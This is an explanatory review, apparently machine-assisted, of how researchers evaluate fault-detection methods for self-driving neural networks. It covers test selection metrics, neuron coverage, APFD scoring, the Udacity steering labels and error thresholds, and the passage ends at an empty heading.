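# How software engineering studies evaluate fault detection for self-driving neural networks

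## What is under test and what counts as a fault

An autonomous driving system (ADS) is the software that drives a vehicle. It contains one or more deep neural networks (DNNs), layered models that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A DNN can perform well on data similar to its training data and fail badly on other data. Software engineering researchers have proposed many methods for finding these errors before the software is used on the road, each with an experiment meant to show that it finds more errors than older methods or finds them with fewer resources. These experiments are difficult to design, first because researchers must decide what is under test and what counts as a fault, which testers of ordinary software can mostly take for granted.

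### Two places for a network in a car

Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe two common designs. In a modular system, sensors collect data, a perception module identifies objects and road events, a planning module sets the trajectory, and a control module operates the vehicle. The DNNs are often in the perception module, where a typical task is semantic segmentation, or assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The output describes the scene, and other software decides how the vehicle should respond.

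In the other design, called end-to-end, a single DNN takes the camera image and returns a driving command, typically a steering angle, with no separate planner. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, chose end-to-end steering models because they are public and earlier testing studies had used them heavily. Much of the evidence in this field therefore comes from small steering networks, and any claim that it applies to a complete modular system has to be argued separately.

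A perception network picks from a list of classes, so its answer either matches the correct class or does not. A steering model instead returns a number, such as 4.1 degrees where a human driver steered 3.6. Most people would hesitate to call that difference an error, so someone has to decide how large a difference must be to count as one.

### Mispredictions, violations and faults

A misprediction is a single model output that is wrong, either because the class differs from the correct one or because the error exceeds a set threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, avoided committing to one threshold for steering. They counted mispredictions at eleven of them, from 0 to 25 degrees in steps of 2.5, and reported the average. (At zero, practically every output is a misprediction.)

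A safety violation is defined by the vehicle's behaviour rather than by any single network output. Ul Haq and colleagues measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane during a drive, and recorded a violation when the distance reached 1.5 metres. Mispredictions and safety violations are both failures, meaning observable wrong behaviour.

A fault is whatever causes failures, and one fault can cause many. Suppose a steering model handles deeply shaded bends badly because its training data contained hardly any. A camera that records 20 images a second takes 60 images during a three-second pass through such a bend. That one fault could therefore cause 60 mispredictions, or a single departure from the lane if the model is actually driving. A method that found all 60 images would score well on a count of mispredictions but would have revealed only one fault. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif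 and colleagues (2024) make this objection to misprediction rates in general in *DeepGD*, and point out that studies of ordinary software testing count faults rather than failures for the same reason.

Faults in ordinary software can be counted, at least in principle. A developer traces a wrong result to a faulty statement, edits it and runs the tests again. If twelve failures disappear together, they shared a fault. Faults in a DNN can't be counted this way, because the program that runs it is generic arithmetic, the same for good and bad models, and everything particular to the model lies in its learned weights. The four steering models that Zhang and colleagues tested have between 2 and 19 million parameters each, and no single parameter determines how a model steers on a shaded bend. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through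 Test Case Diversity*, call the notion of a fault "elusive" in DNNs because their logic is not explicit, as it is in code.

Testers of ordinary software assume that inputs which run through the same part of the code will pass or fail together, so they let a few inputs stand for many. Researchers tried to apply this idea to neural networks with neuron coverage, which measures how many of a network's neurons a set of inputs activates. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that the assumption does not hold for neural networks, because activating neurons does not exercise the network's hidden logic in the way that executing a line of code exercises that line.

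Repairing a DNN also differs from repairing code, because engineers retrain it with more data, which shifts weights throughout the model. Zhang and colleagues retrained their largest steering model, Epoch, on its original data plus 50 to 200 newly selected images. Its accuracy on the remaining test images fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average, while another of their models gained about 2 points after the same retraining. Researchers therefore can't simply confirm a fault by repairing it, as they can with code, because retraining also changes the rest of the model. Instead, they estimate faults, usually by clustering similar mispredictions and treating each cluster as one fault.

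### Three kinds of method

The first kind of method selects or orders inputs. The tester has a large pool of unlabeled images and can label only some of them. A test selection metric scores each image or candidate set of images, and the tester labels the best-scoring ones first. A detection is a selected image whose label shows that the model mispredicted it. Under the stricter count, a detection is a fault that at least one selected image represents. Some metrics measure how uncertain the model is, some how varied the selected set is, and some how far an image lies from the training data. Of the 15 metrics that Zhang and colleagues compared, five need the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its classes. A steering model produces no such probabilities, so those five cannot be used to test it.

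Studies usually justify test selection by the cost of labelling, which may require the judgement of several experts. This is convincing for perception but much less so for steering data, where the car logs the driver's steering with every image and labels cost almost nothing. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan et al.) also gives a reason that suits steering data better, which is that running tests on simulators or real hardware is expensive regardless of who supplies the labels.

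A second group of methods generates driving scenarios. A scenario specifies conditions such as the road, traffic and weather, and a simulator runs it. Ul Haq and colleagues represent a scenario as a list of 32 values, with constraints that rule out impossible or illegal combinations, such as driving faster than 20 km/h on a steep curved road. Song and colleagues divide the generators into knowledge-based ones, which rely on experts, data-driven ones, which extract scenarios from recorded or synthetic data, and search-based ones, which use an optimisation algorithm to explore possible scenarios. A detection here is a scenario in which the vehicle violates a safety requirement, for example by leaving its lane or hitting something. Finding these scenarios is slow. Ul Haq and colleagues spent around 350 hours simulating a little over 700 scenarios, or about half an hour each.

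A failure predictor is a monitor that runs alongside the driving model while the car is driving. It raises an alarm when it predicts a failure, ideally early enough for a human or a backup system to take over. ThirdEye, which Stocco and colleagues published in 2022, does this with attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the model's output. A detection is an alarm followed by a failure within a set time. A monitor must also stay silent when no failure is coming, because one that raised alarms constantly would catch every failure and still be useless. Monitoring and scenario generation can overlap. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), for example, uses forecasts of misbehaviour to decide where to concentrate testing.

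### The parts of an evaluation

These methods differ, but the experiments that evaluate them have the same seven parts: a subject model, a pool of inputs, the method itself, a budget, an oracle (the rule or label that decides whether an output or a drive is wrong), a score, and a baseline for comparison.

| Part | Selecting or ordering inputs | Generating scenarios | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
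| Subject model | A perception or steering DNN | A DNN or a whole ADS in a simulator | The driving model that the monitor watches |
| Input pool | Images whose labels the method may not use | Every scenario the simulator's settings allow | Drives with and without failures |
| Method | Test selection metric | Scenario generator | Failure predictor |
| Budget | Number of images to label | Simulation time | Driving or simulation time |
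| Oracle | Label, plus an error threshold for steering | Safety requirement | Safety requirement, plus a time window |
| Score | Mispredictions or estimated faults found | Violations found | Correct alarms against misses and false alarms |
| Baseline | Random selection or a rival metric | Random scenarios or a rival generator | A rival monitor |

Zhang and colleagues define the selection case formally. Given a model *M*, a test set *X* and a budget *b*, the method must choose a subset *S* of exactly *b* inputs from *X* on which *M* performs as badly as possible. Their budgets are 50, 100, 150 and 200 images. The experiment is possible because the researchers hold labels for the entire pool. They withhold the labels from the method while it chooses, then use them to count the faults it caught.

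A fault-detection score means little unless the reader knows the selection budget and the oracle, as an invented example shows. If a model mispredicts 449 images, or 8 percent of a pool of 5,614, a random selection of 100 will catch 8 on average. A metric that catches 40 does five times as well, and a perfect one would catch 100, about twelve times as many as chance. With a budget of 1,000 images, random selection catches about 80, but no method can catch more than 449, so the largest possible advantage over chance falls to less than sixfold. Lowering the oracle's error threshold would also increase the number of mispredictions.

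The choice of baseline matters as much. On image classifiers, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that random selection generally did far worse than the other approaches, while their own method, *DeepGD*, beat the second-best alternative by at most 4 percentage points. Nearly any of the serious candidates would have looked successful if compared only with random selection.

### Offline and online testing

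Offline testing runs the model on existing images, so the model's output does not affect the next image. The images may come from a real camera or a simulator, and each has a label. The tester compares the model's answer for each image with the label, often using the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the difference.

In online testing, the model drives the car. Ul Haq and colleagues describe a loop in which the simulator produces an image, the model returns a steering angle, and the simulator moves the car accordingly and produces the next image from the car's new position. The tester no longer needs a correct angle for each moment and can instead check from the trajectory whether the car stayed in its lane. A physical car on a closed track or public road creates the same feedback loop, at greater cost and risk.

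A model that steers one degree too far to the left on every image makes only small, identical errors in offline testing, because the images come from a drive in which a human kept the car centred. In online testing, the same errors make the car drift until the camera records the road from positions that a careful driver would never occupy, where the model may fail. Errors can therefore accumulate online but not offline, and Ul Haq and colleagues found many safety violations online that offline testing had missed. They also observed in 2021 that most techniques for testing DNNs had been evaluated only offline.

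### The Udacity steering data

Much of that offline work uses a dataset that Udacity, an online education company, released for a public competition to predict a human driver's steering from camera images. Most testing studies use a version with 33,808 training images and 5,614 test images, which a forward-facing camera recorded at about 20 per second. The test images cover less than five minutes of driving, all in sunshine. Zhang and colleagues were still using them in 2026.

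Papers describe even basic facts about the data differently. Ul Haq and colleagues describe two videos, one for training and one for testing. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, list five training videos, from 99 to 791 seconds long. These total 1,694 seconds, or 33,880 images at 20 images a second, which is very close to the actual number. The single training video that Ul Haq and colleagues describe is therefore most likely five drives joined together, on roads that range from a divided highway to a two-lane road with very tight turns.

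Each image is labeled with the human driver's steering, which Ul Haq and colleagues give as a number from -1 (25 degrees left) to +1 (25 degrees right). The 25-degree figure is a convention among researchers rather than a documented property of the data. Ul Haq and colleagues say in a footnote that they follow the interpretation in *DeepTest* (2017), by Tian and colleagues, and could find no explicit statement of the unit anywhere else. *DeepTest* gives the car a maximum steering angle of 25 degrees and divides by 25. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) also treats the labels as angles already divided by 25.

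Other studies interpret the labels of the same images differently. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (Valiente, Zaman and colleagues, 2019) treats them as steering-wheel angles in radians, and its plot caption implies that some fall outside the range from -1 to 1. Du and colleagues take the label to be one divided by the turning radius in metres. This reading is hard to believe, since a label of 0.5 would then mean a turn with a two-metre radius, which no ordinary car can make.

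The choice between degrees and radians changes the reported numbers considerably. Ul Haq and colleagues measured an MAE of 0.034 for Autumn, one of the public steering models from the competition. That is 0.85 degrees under the usual convention, and 1.9 degrees if the labels are radians. The choice doesn't affect rankings of models by average error, because a different unit multiplies every error by the same factor, but it does change which outputs exceed a threshold set in degrees. An error limit of 5 degrees corresponds to a difference between prediction and label of 0.2 under the usual convention and 0.087 if the labels are radians, so the same output can be acceptable in one study and a misprediction in another.

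## The standard evaluation on benchmark classifiers

Researchers developed most test selection metrics on image classifiers, which output class labels and so avoid the question of whether angles are in degrees or radians. The usual subject is a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 images, or sorts the 60,000 small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes such as cats and trucks. Studies of driving models adopted the design of these experiments and often the metrics too.

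### How the experiment runs

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each labelled with the correct digit. The experimenter trains a classifier on the training images and runs it on all the test images. The metric then gives each test image a score, which may depend on the classifier's output, the activity inside the network or the training data, but not on the test labels. The experimenter sorts the images by score and checks the classifier's predictions against the labels, starting from the top of the list. With a budget of 100 labels, the result is the number of misclassified images among the first 100.

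Labeling data outside the laboratory can take a great deal of work. Feng, Wan and colleagues note in *DeepGini* (2019) that more than 49,000 workers took about nine years to label the millions of pictures in ImageNet.

Accurate digit classifiers make few errors for a metric to detect. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) trained MNIST networks that averaged 99.15 percent accuracy, or 85 errors in 10,000 images. A random sample of 100 images would contain 0.85 errors on average, while a perfect metric would rank all 85 misclassified images first.

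### Scores from the class probabilities

A classifier normally ends in a softmax layer, which converts its raw outputs into one probability per class, adding up to 1. DeepGini, the metric that Feng and colleagues proposed, needs only these probabilities:

DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

For an image with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. For (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), it is 1 − 0.815 = 0.185. The tester labels the first image sooner because the classifier is less sure of it. The score is the chance that two classes drawn at random according to these probabilities will differ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The highest possible score is 0.667 for three classes and 0.9 for ten.

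*Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) uses entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With natural logarithms, the same two images score 1.03 and 0.39. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is almost equivalent to their DeepGini score, but prefer DeepGini because it is simpler to compute and explain. An even simpler score is 1 minus the highest probability, which gives 0.5 and 0.1.

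These formulas can rank the same images differently. For one image with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), DeepGini gives 0.50 and 0.56, so it ranks the second image first, as does entropy. One minus the highest probability gives 0.5 and 0.4, which reverses the order.

They also share a weakness, because a classifier can be confidently wrong. In an example from Byun and colleagues, a network classifies an altered picture of an ostrich as a panda with 99 percent confidence. The picture's DeepGini score would be about 0.02, near the bottom of the list.

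### Scores from inside the network

*DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, introduced neuron coverage as a counterpart to code coverage, which is the share of a program's code that its tests execute. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold, picked by the tester, on at least one test input.

Later variants are more detailed. One divides each neuron's range of training values into *k* sections and counts how many sections the tests reach (*k*-multisection coverage). Others count the neurons whose values go outside their training range, or the neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test (top-*k* coverage).

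Coverage is a property of a set of images, so ranking the images also requires a rule. The coverage-total rule sorts images by how many neurons each covers on its own. The coverage-additional rule repeatedly picks the image that covers the most neurons not yet covered. Suppose image A covers neurons 1 to 6, image B covers 1 to 5 and image C covers only 7 and 8. Coverage-total gives the order A, B, C, while coverage-additional gives A, C, B, because B adds nothing new after A.

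Both rules quickly run into problems in practice. Feng and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.75, 22 of the 10,000 MNIST test images were enough to match the neuron coverage of the whole set. Coverage-additional can't rank the remaining images because none of them adds coverage. Under top-k coverage, every image covers the same number of neurons, so coverage-total can't rank them either. When each neuron's range was split into 1,000 sections, it took 8,814 images to reach maximum coverage, but ordering the test set that way took about nine and a half hours.

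In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) objected that counting neurons reveals little about the value of any single image. Their alternative, surprise adequacy, measures how much the network's internal response to a new image differs from its responses to the training images. They record each response as an activation trace, a list of chosen neurons' activation values, usually from one layer.

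Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how crowded the training traces are around the new trace. It places a small bell-shaped curve on every training trace, averages the heights of all the curves at the position of the new trace, and takes the negative logarithm of that average. With natural logarithms, an image scores 2.3 higher if the average is ten times lower.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio of two distances. Suppose the network classifies a new image as a 3. Then *a* is the distance from the image's trace to the nearest training trace that the network also classified as a 3, and *b* is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. DSA is *a*/*b*, so it is 0.8 when *a* = 4 and *b* = 5, and a closer match with *a* = 1 lowers it to 0.2. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) measures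 *b* from the new image's trace instead, so DSA values from different papers are not always the same quantity.

Kim and colleagues restrict DSA to classifiers, because its ratio is meaningless for steering angles, which have no class boundaries. LSA does not need classes. They also define surprise coverage, which divides the scale of surprise into equal bands and measures the share of bands that a test set reaches. They reason that a good test set should range from familiar images to strange ones.

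### Scoring the whole ordering with APFD

A count at a single budget can mislead, because one metric may be ahead after 50 labels and behind after 200. Many studies therefore report the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which scores the whole ordering. For *n* inputs, of which the model mispredicts *k*, let o₁ to o_k be the positions of the mispredictions in the list. Then:

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + o₂ + … + o_k) / (k × n) + 1 / (2n)

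Suppose there are 10 inputs and the mispredictions are at positions 1, 2 and 5. The positions add up to 8, so APFD is 1 − 8/30 + 1/20 = 0.783. The best possible order puts the mispredictions at 1, 2 and 3 and scores 0.85. The worst puts them at 8, 9 and 10 and scores 0.15. A random order averages 0.5.

The best score is below 1 because even in a perfect ordering, the three mispredictions take up the first three places. In general, the best possible APFD is 1 minus half the error rate, and the worst is half the error rate. A perfect ordering scores 0.995 for a model that gets 1 percent of inputs wrong, but only 0.80 for a model that gets 40 percent wrong. A score of 0.85 is well short of perfect on the first model but higher than any possible score on the second. Raw APFD is therefore useful for comparing metrics on the same model and test set, but not for comparing results across models with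 different error rates.

Feng and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the score so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1, which changes 0.783 to 0.905. Byun and colleagues instead plot the total number of errors found after each input and divide the area under that curve by the area for a perfect order. The same example then scores 25/27, or 0.926, and a random order of these ten inputs would average 0.61 instead of 0.5. Papers use the name APFD for all three measures.

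### The replication by Weiss and Tonella

Feng and colleagues reported that DeepGini had a rescaled APFD of 0.984 on MNIST, while no coverage method, including surprise coverage, scored above 0.658. Top-k coverage scored 0.023, which looks suspicious. Reversing an ordering turns a score of *s* into 1 − *s*, so the same list read from the bottom would score 0.977.

Weiss and Tonella repeated the experiment in 2022 with code they wrote from scratch. They compared 39 methods: DeepGini, 24 versions of neuron coverage, 10 of surprise adequacy and four other measures of uncertainty. Their datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and IMDB (film reviews to classify as positive or negative). They trained 100 models on each, since chance differences in training can change how well a method performs.

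For difficult inputs, Weiss and Tonella also used corrupted data, such as blurred or noisy pictures and reviews with typing errors, instead of the adversarial examples that Feng and colleagues had mixed in. Adversarial examples are images that an attacker alters just enough to make the network answer wrongly. The attack typically stops once a wrong class narrowly overtakes the right one, which leaves several classes with similar probabilities. DeepGini and entropy pick out exactly this pattern, so Weiss and Tonella thought adversarial examples gave those scores an unfair advantage.

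The table gives a selection of their APFD results in percent. The "mixed" columns are for test sets that combine ordinary and corrupted images.

| Method | MNIST | MNIST, mixed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, mixed | Time on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75, total rule | 38.6 | 45.0 | 48.6 | 46.5 | 11 s |
| Top-1 coverage, additional rule | 49.8 | 56.0 | 50.1 | 50.6 | 42 s |
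| LSA, computed per class | 87.5 | 65.1 | 49.8 | 47.3 | 152 s |
| DSA | 92.5 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 57.9 | 1,060 s |
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 1 s |
| Entropy | 98.2 | 87.3 | 71.0 | 69.0 | 1 s |
| 1 minus highest probability | 98.2 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 1 s |

DeepGini again outperformed neuron coverage and surprise adequacy, with strong statistical support. Most neuron coverage methods did about as well as a random order, or worse. Top-k coverage scored 49.8 percent on MNIST, so the earlier 0.023 was probably a quirk of the original implementation. DeepGini's score also depended on the type of difficult input, falling from above 98 percent on adversarial images to 87.8 percent on corrupted ones.

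Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DeepGini and one of the simplest scores available, 1 minus the highest probability. The evidence for this comes from their three image datasets. Their fourth dataset, IMDB, has only two classes, and in that case DeepGini, entropy and the simple score all fall as the highest probability rises. They must therefore rank inputs in the same order, and the paper reports identical results for them.

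Weiss and Tonella do not state whether they rescaled their scores. If they did not, part of the drop from MNIST to CIFAR-10 comes from how APFD is calculated. Their CIFAR-10 networks misclassified about 31 percent of ordinary test images, which caps raw APFD at roughly 85 percent. Rescaling would raise DeepGini's 70.9 to about 80 but would not change the ranking of methods within a column.

They also tested whether the selected inputs were useful for retraining, and here the methods differed much less. On the mixed MNIST set, retraining with randomly chosen images raised accuracy from 93.68 to 95.52 percent, and choosing them with DeepGini added another 0.89 points. Some coverage methods did worse than random selection, by as much as 1.87 points on the same set. Feng and colleagues had reported a much larger benefit, with accuracy after retraining averaging 96 percent for DeepGini and 83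 to 85 percent for coverage methods. However, they retrained and evaluated on adversarial images and did not include random selection in that comparison.

Ma and colleagues had already found a similar result in 2019, when the highest class probability was among the best predictors of misclassification and clearly better than surprise adequacy. Their uncertainty scores correlated with misclassification at about 0.4 on real images and 0.6 when they added adversarial ones, so adversarial images made the scores look better there too. It is less certain how far DSA falls behind. Byun and colleagues found that it did nearly as well as entropy on digits, with 94.3 percent against 94.8 percent for their most accurate network.

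Later studies have mostly changed how the comparison is set up. Weiss and Tonella counted every misclassified input as a separate fault, but *DeepGD* rejected that assumption in 2024. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared 15 metrics and included steering models, on which DeepGini cannot run.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

Coverage might rank individual images badly and still be a sensible measure of a whole test set, which is closer to what *DeepXplore* proposed. Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage with ordinary code coverage, measured on the Python code that trains and runs the networks, and concluded that neuron coverage was a much better guide to how thoroughly a set of inputs tests a network. The full MNIST test set covered between 57.7 and 83.6 percent of neurons in their three digit-recognition networks, so a test set could still score higher. Neither finding shows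 that a test set with higher coverage finds more errors.

The evidence for that link came largely from adversarial images. According to Ma and colleagues, coverage rose in the experiments behind *DeepGauge*, a 2018 set of finer coverage measures, when adversarial images replaced ordinary test images. This is weak support because an attack may push neurons into states that natural images never produce, even natural images the network gets wrong.

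Aghababaeyan and colleagues looked for a link between coverage and faults in natural images, using four datasets and five network designs. They compared each test subset's coverage with the number of faults it revealed, which they estimated by clustering, and found no correlation. They also cite earlier studies in which coverage correlated with misclassifications when the test set contained adversarial images, but not significantly when all the images were natural.

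Their result depends partly on how they count faults. In preliminary experiments, neither coverage nor the image diversity measures they favour correlated significantly with plain misprediction rates. Diversity did better only after they switched to estimated faults. Coverage did poorly on both measures, so a reader who distrusts the clustering used to estimate faults has no more reason to trust coverage.

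The case for neuron coverage is stronger when it is used to generate new test inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison between coverage-driven generation, which looks for inputs that raise coverage, and gradient-based generation, which uses the network's gradients to find changes that cause errors. Gradient-based generation again found more defects and improved the networks' robustness more. But retraining on the inputs it produced did not repair the defects that coverage-driven generation had found. Coverage-driven generation apparently finds different kinds of errors, which is a reason to keep it as a supplement.

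Some researchers still offer coverage as a measure of test adequacy. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that reports several coverage measures so that developers can judge whether they have tested a network enough. The 22 digits that matched the neuron coverage of 10,000 are a good reason for caution, since nobody would accept 22 digits as an adequate test. For natural images, the evidence is fairly clearly against using coverage to estimate how many faults a test set will reveal. It is still an open question whether coverage can usefully guide a test generator.

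### Why this setting is easy

Digit classification requires no error threshold, so two laboratories that run the same network on the same images will count the same errors. The network also outputs class probabilities, and all the best-performing scores in the replication depend on them.

Byun and colleagues lost both advantages when they moved from digits to TaxiNet, a research network that uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. TaxiNet outputs two numbers, so they could not use entropy or DSA. Instead they used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and takes the spread of the outputs as the score.

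They also had to define an error, and chose a mean absolute error above 0.25 on outputs scaled from −1 to 1. This measure averages the errors in the two outputs, so an estimate that is off by 0.4 in heading and 0.05 in distance counts as correct. On their version of APFD, the TaxiNet scores ranged from 75 to 86 percent, compared with 87 to 95 percent for digits.

Benchmark images are also largely independent of one another. The order of the MNIST test set doesn't matter, and a classifier that misreads one digit is no more likely to misread the next. Consecutive images from a drive, however, look much alike, so a metric that ranks one of them highly will probably rank its neighbours almost as highly. A tester with a budget of 100 labels could use them all on five seconds of driving in the Udacity images.

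Running a classifier is also fast, and the experiment depends on this because all the scores defined here require the tester to run the model on every input before ranking any of them. Feng and colleagues reasonably call this running time negligible, since DeepGini ordered 10,000 digits in 0.45 seconds. Simulated drives took half an hour each in the experiments of Ul Haq and colleagues, and at that rate 10,000 driving scenarios would take almost seven months. The tester would then already know which drives ended in a violation and would have no reason to rank them.

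## Deciding when a driving model's output is wrong

A steering label records only one driver's steering angle at one moment, and a slightly different angle would usually have been just as safe. Tian and colleagues write in *DeepTest* that there is usually "no single correct steering angle" for an image. Every score in an experiment on a steering model therefore depends on the error threshold the tester chooses.

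### One driver's choice as the correct answer

Ul Haq and colleagues attribute steering angles above 3 degrees in the Udacity test drive to real curves, and smaller fluctuations to the driver's natural movements, which continue on straight road. On a straight stretch, the label might be 2.8 degrees to the left for no reason visible in the image. A model that steers straight ahead is then scored as 2.8 degrees off, although most passengers would prefer its driving.

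A simulator computes its labels from the path of the road, so they are much smoother than human labels. The same output can count as wrong when compared with a human label but correct when compared with a simulated one.

In some scenes, the safe steering angles are far apart. For example, a driver can pass a pothole on the left or the right, but the label records only the side the driver chose. A model that picks the other side gets a large error, while a model that steers into the pothole gets about half as much. Any error threshold that accepts the safe alternative therefore also accepts hitting the pothole.

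### Where the 2.5-degree threshold comes from

Ul Haq and colleagues tried to base the threshold on how far a steering error would move the car. They asked what error would take it about one metre from the centre of its lane, which domain experts judged to be the safe limit. They assumed a speed of 30 km/h, the slowest at which their simulated car drives on normal roads, and a time of 2.7 seconds, a conservative figure for how long a driver takes to react and brake.

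At 30 km/h a car covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds. If it drives that distance in a straight line and ends up one metre to the side, the angle between its path and the lane is arctan(1/22.5), or about 2.5 degrees. This matches the study's threshold, which is 0.1 on the label scale from -1 to 1.

The same triangle gives a much stricter limit at higher speeds. At 100 km/h the car covers 75 metres in the same time, and the angle falls to about 0.8 degrees. The original speed assumption is lenient, and it affects the limit more than the cautious reaction time does.

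The triangle also wrongly treats a steering error as a fixed error in the direction of travel. *DeepTest* describes the labels as angles of the front wheels, and a car whose front wheels point 2.5 degrees too far to the left follows a circle, so its heading error grows with every metre. With 2.8 metres between the axles, and ignoring tyre slip, such a car would be almost four metres off course after 22.5 metres. The last column of the table shows the largest constant steering error that would keep the car within one metre of its course.

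| Speed | Distance in 2.7 s | Limit if the car leaves in a straight line | Limit if the front wheels stay turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 22.5 m | 2.5° | 0.63° |
| 50 km/h | 37.5 m | 1.5° | 0.23° |
| 100 km/h | 75 m | 0.8° | 0.06° |

These limits would be far too strict for a single image, since a model's errors change from one image to the next and partly cancel out. It is also unclear what the labels measure. If they are steering-wheel angles in radians, as Valiente and colleagues assume, and the front wheels turn one degree for every 15 degrees of the steering wheel, a constant difference of 0.1 moves the car only 0.6 metres.

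Ul Haq and colleagues apply the 2.5-degree limit to the mean absolute error over a whole scenario rather than to single images. Another problem is that this mean ignores the direction of the errors. A model that alternates between steering 3 degrees too far left and 3 degrees too far right has a mean error of 3 degrees and fails, even though the car stays more or less in its lane, while a model that always steers 2 degrees too far left passes and drifts off the road. Halving the limit did not change their conclusions, so 2.5 degrees was a reasonable working figure for that study, but it is a poor safety limit for judging individual images at motorway speed.

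Even the errors are hard to reproduce. The public steering model Chauffeur has a published root mean squared error (RMSE) of 0.058, a measure that gives large errors more weight than the mean absolute error does. Ul Haq and colleagues ran the same pre-trained model and got 0.092. Under the usual conversion to degrees, that is 2.3 instead of 1.5. They attribute the difference to different versions of Python and its libraries. A difference that large would change how many images exceed any fixed error threshold.

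### Fifteen metrics on the same terms

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison that covers steering. They tested 15 selection metrics, including random selection, in 30 settings, each a combination of a network and a test set. Of the 13 networks, three read MNIST digits, four steer, two recognise malicious Android apps and four classify film reviews. Thirteen settings use each network's ordinary test set. In the other 17, half of the inputs are ordinary and half come from different conditions, such as corrupted images, adversarial images or apps from a later year.

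The study averages its results over four budgets of 50 to 200 inputs, so the highest possible average for a metric is 125 mispredictions. Metrics with a random element were run three times. A statistical test then grouped the metrics in each setting so that differences were significant between groups but not within them.

Across the 22 classification settings, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) found 105.11 mispredictions on average and was in the best group in 21 of them. DeepGini found 59.14, entropy 58.60, and random selection about 16. Weiss and Tonella had found the opposite order on images. On the ordinary film reviews, the model mispredicted between 116 and 124 of the 125 reviews DSA selected. An independent replication would be useful because this result is so close to perfect.

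Five of the metrics, including DSA, DeepGini and entropy, cannot run on steering models. Of the remaining ten, neuron coverage ranked first. It averaged 66.09 mispredictions and was in the best group in six of the eight steering settings. It took 55 seconds to run on all eight settings, while *k*-multisection coverage took over half an hour.

Neuron coverage did badly on natural images in the classifier studies, so this result is worth examining closely. The table gives the average number of mispredictions for four of the ten methods.

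| Network and test images | Random | Neuron coverage | *k*-multisection coverage | Likelihood-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave2V1, ordinary | 41.8 | 72.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Dave2V2, ordinary | 38.7 | 56.1 | 38.9 | 72.0 |
| Dave2V3, ordinary | 34.9 | 29.4 | 53.2 | 38.4 |
| Epoch, ordinary | 27.3 | 57.7 | 36.0 | 17.2 |
| Epoch, half corrupted | 31.5 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 43.4 |
| Epoch, half adversarial | 56.4 | 122.0 | 100.5 | 53.9 |
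| Epoch, more sharp turns | 47.6 | 61.5 | 42.8 | 43.8 |
| Epoch, half from another driving dataset | 28.3 | 61.2 | 31.1 | 28.3 |
| Average | 38.3 | 66.1 | 52.2 | 45.3 |

Neuron coverage was best in six of eight settings, but this result is much less general than it sounds. Five of those six settings used one network, Epoch. On ordinary images, coverage was best on two of four networks, came second to likelihood-based surprise on Dave2V2, and did worse than random selection on Dave2V3.

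An older result may explain why Epoch is different. In *DeepTest*, Tian and colleagues measured neuron coverage image by image and found that it correlated with the steering angle at 0.78 on Epoch, but only at about -0.1 on Chauffeur and Rambo. If Zhang and colleagues' copy of Epoch behaves the same way, the images with the highest coverage are mostly strong turns to one side, and steering errors tend to be larger in turns. The results on the set with extra sharp turns fit this explanation. Random selection does much better there than on ordinary images (47.6 against 27.3), and coverage's advantage over random selection shrinks from a factor of 2.1 to 1.3.

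A much simpler method would then be to sort the images by the size of the steering angle the model predicts, which needs no access to its neurons. Zhang and colleagues did not include that baseline. Until someone does, their advice to use neuron coverage for steering models rests mainly on the results for Epoch.

The study also tested whether the selected inputs could estimate a model's overall performance, and random selection did well compared with other methods. For steering models, the estimate from random selection was off by 1.6 percentage points on average, while the estimate from neuron coverage was off by 20. This is expected, since a set chosen for its errors makes the model look worse than it is. A tester who wants both a list of failures and a failure rate therefore has to label two sets of images.

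A clustering metric called PACE gave the largest average gain for retraining steering models, at 5.25 points. Nearly all of that came from the adversarial setting, where the gain was 40.66 points. The average gain over the other seven settings was 0.2 points.

### What the averaged count measures

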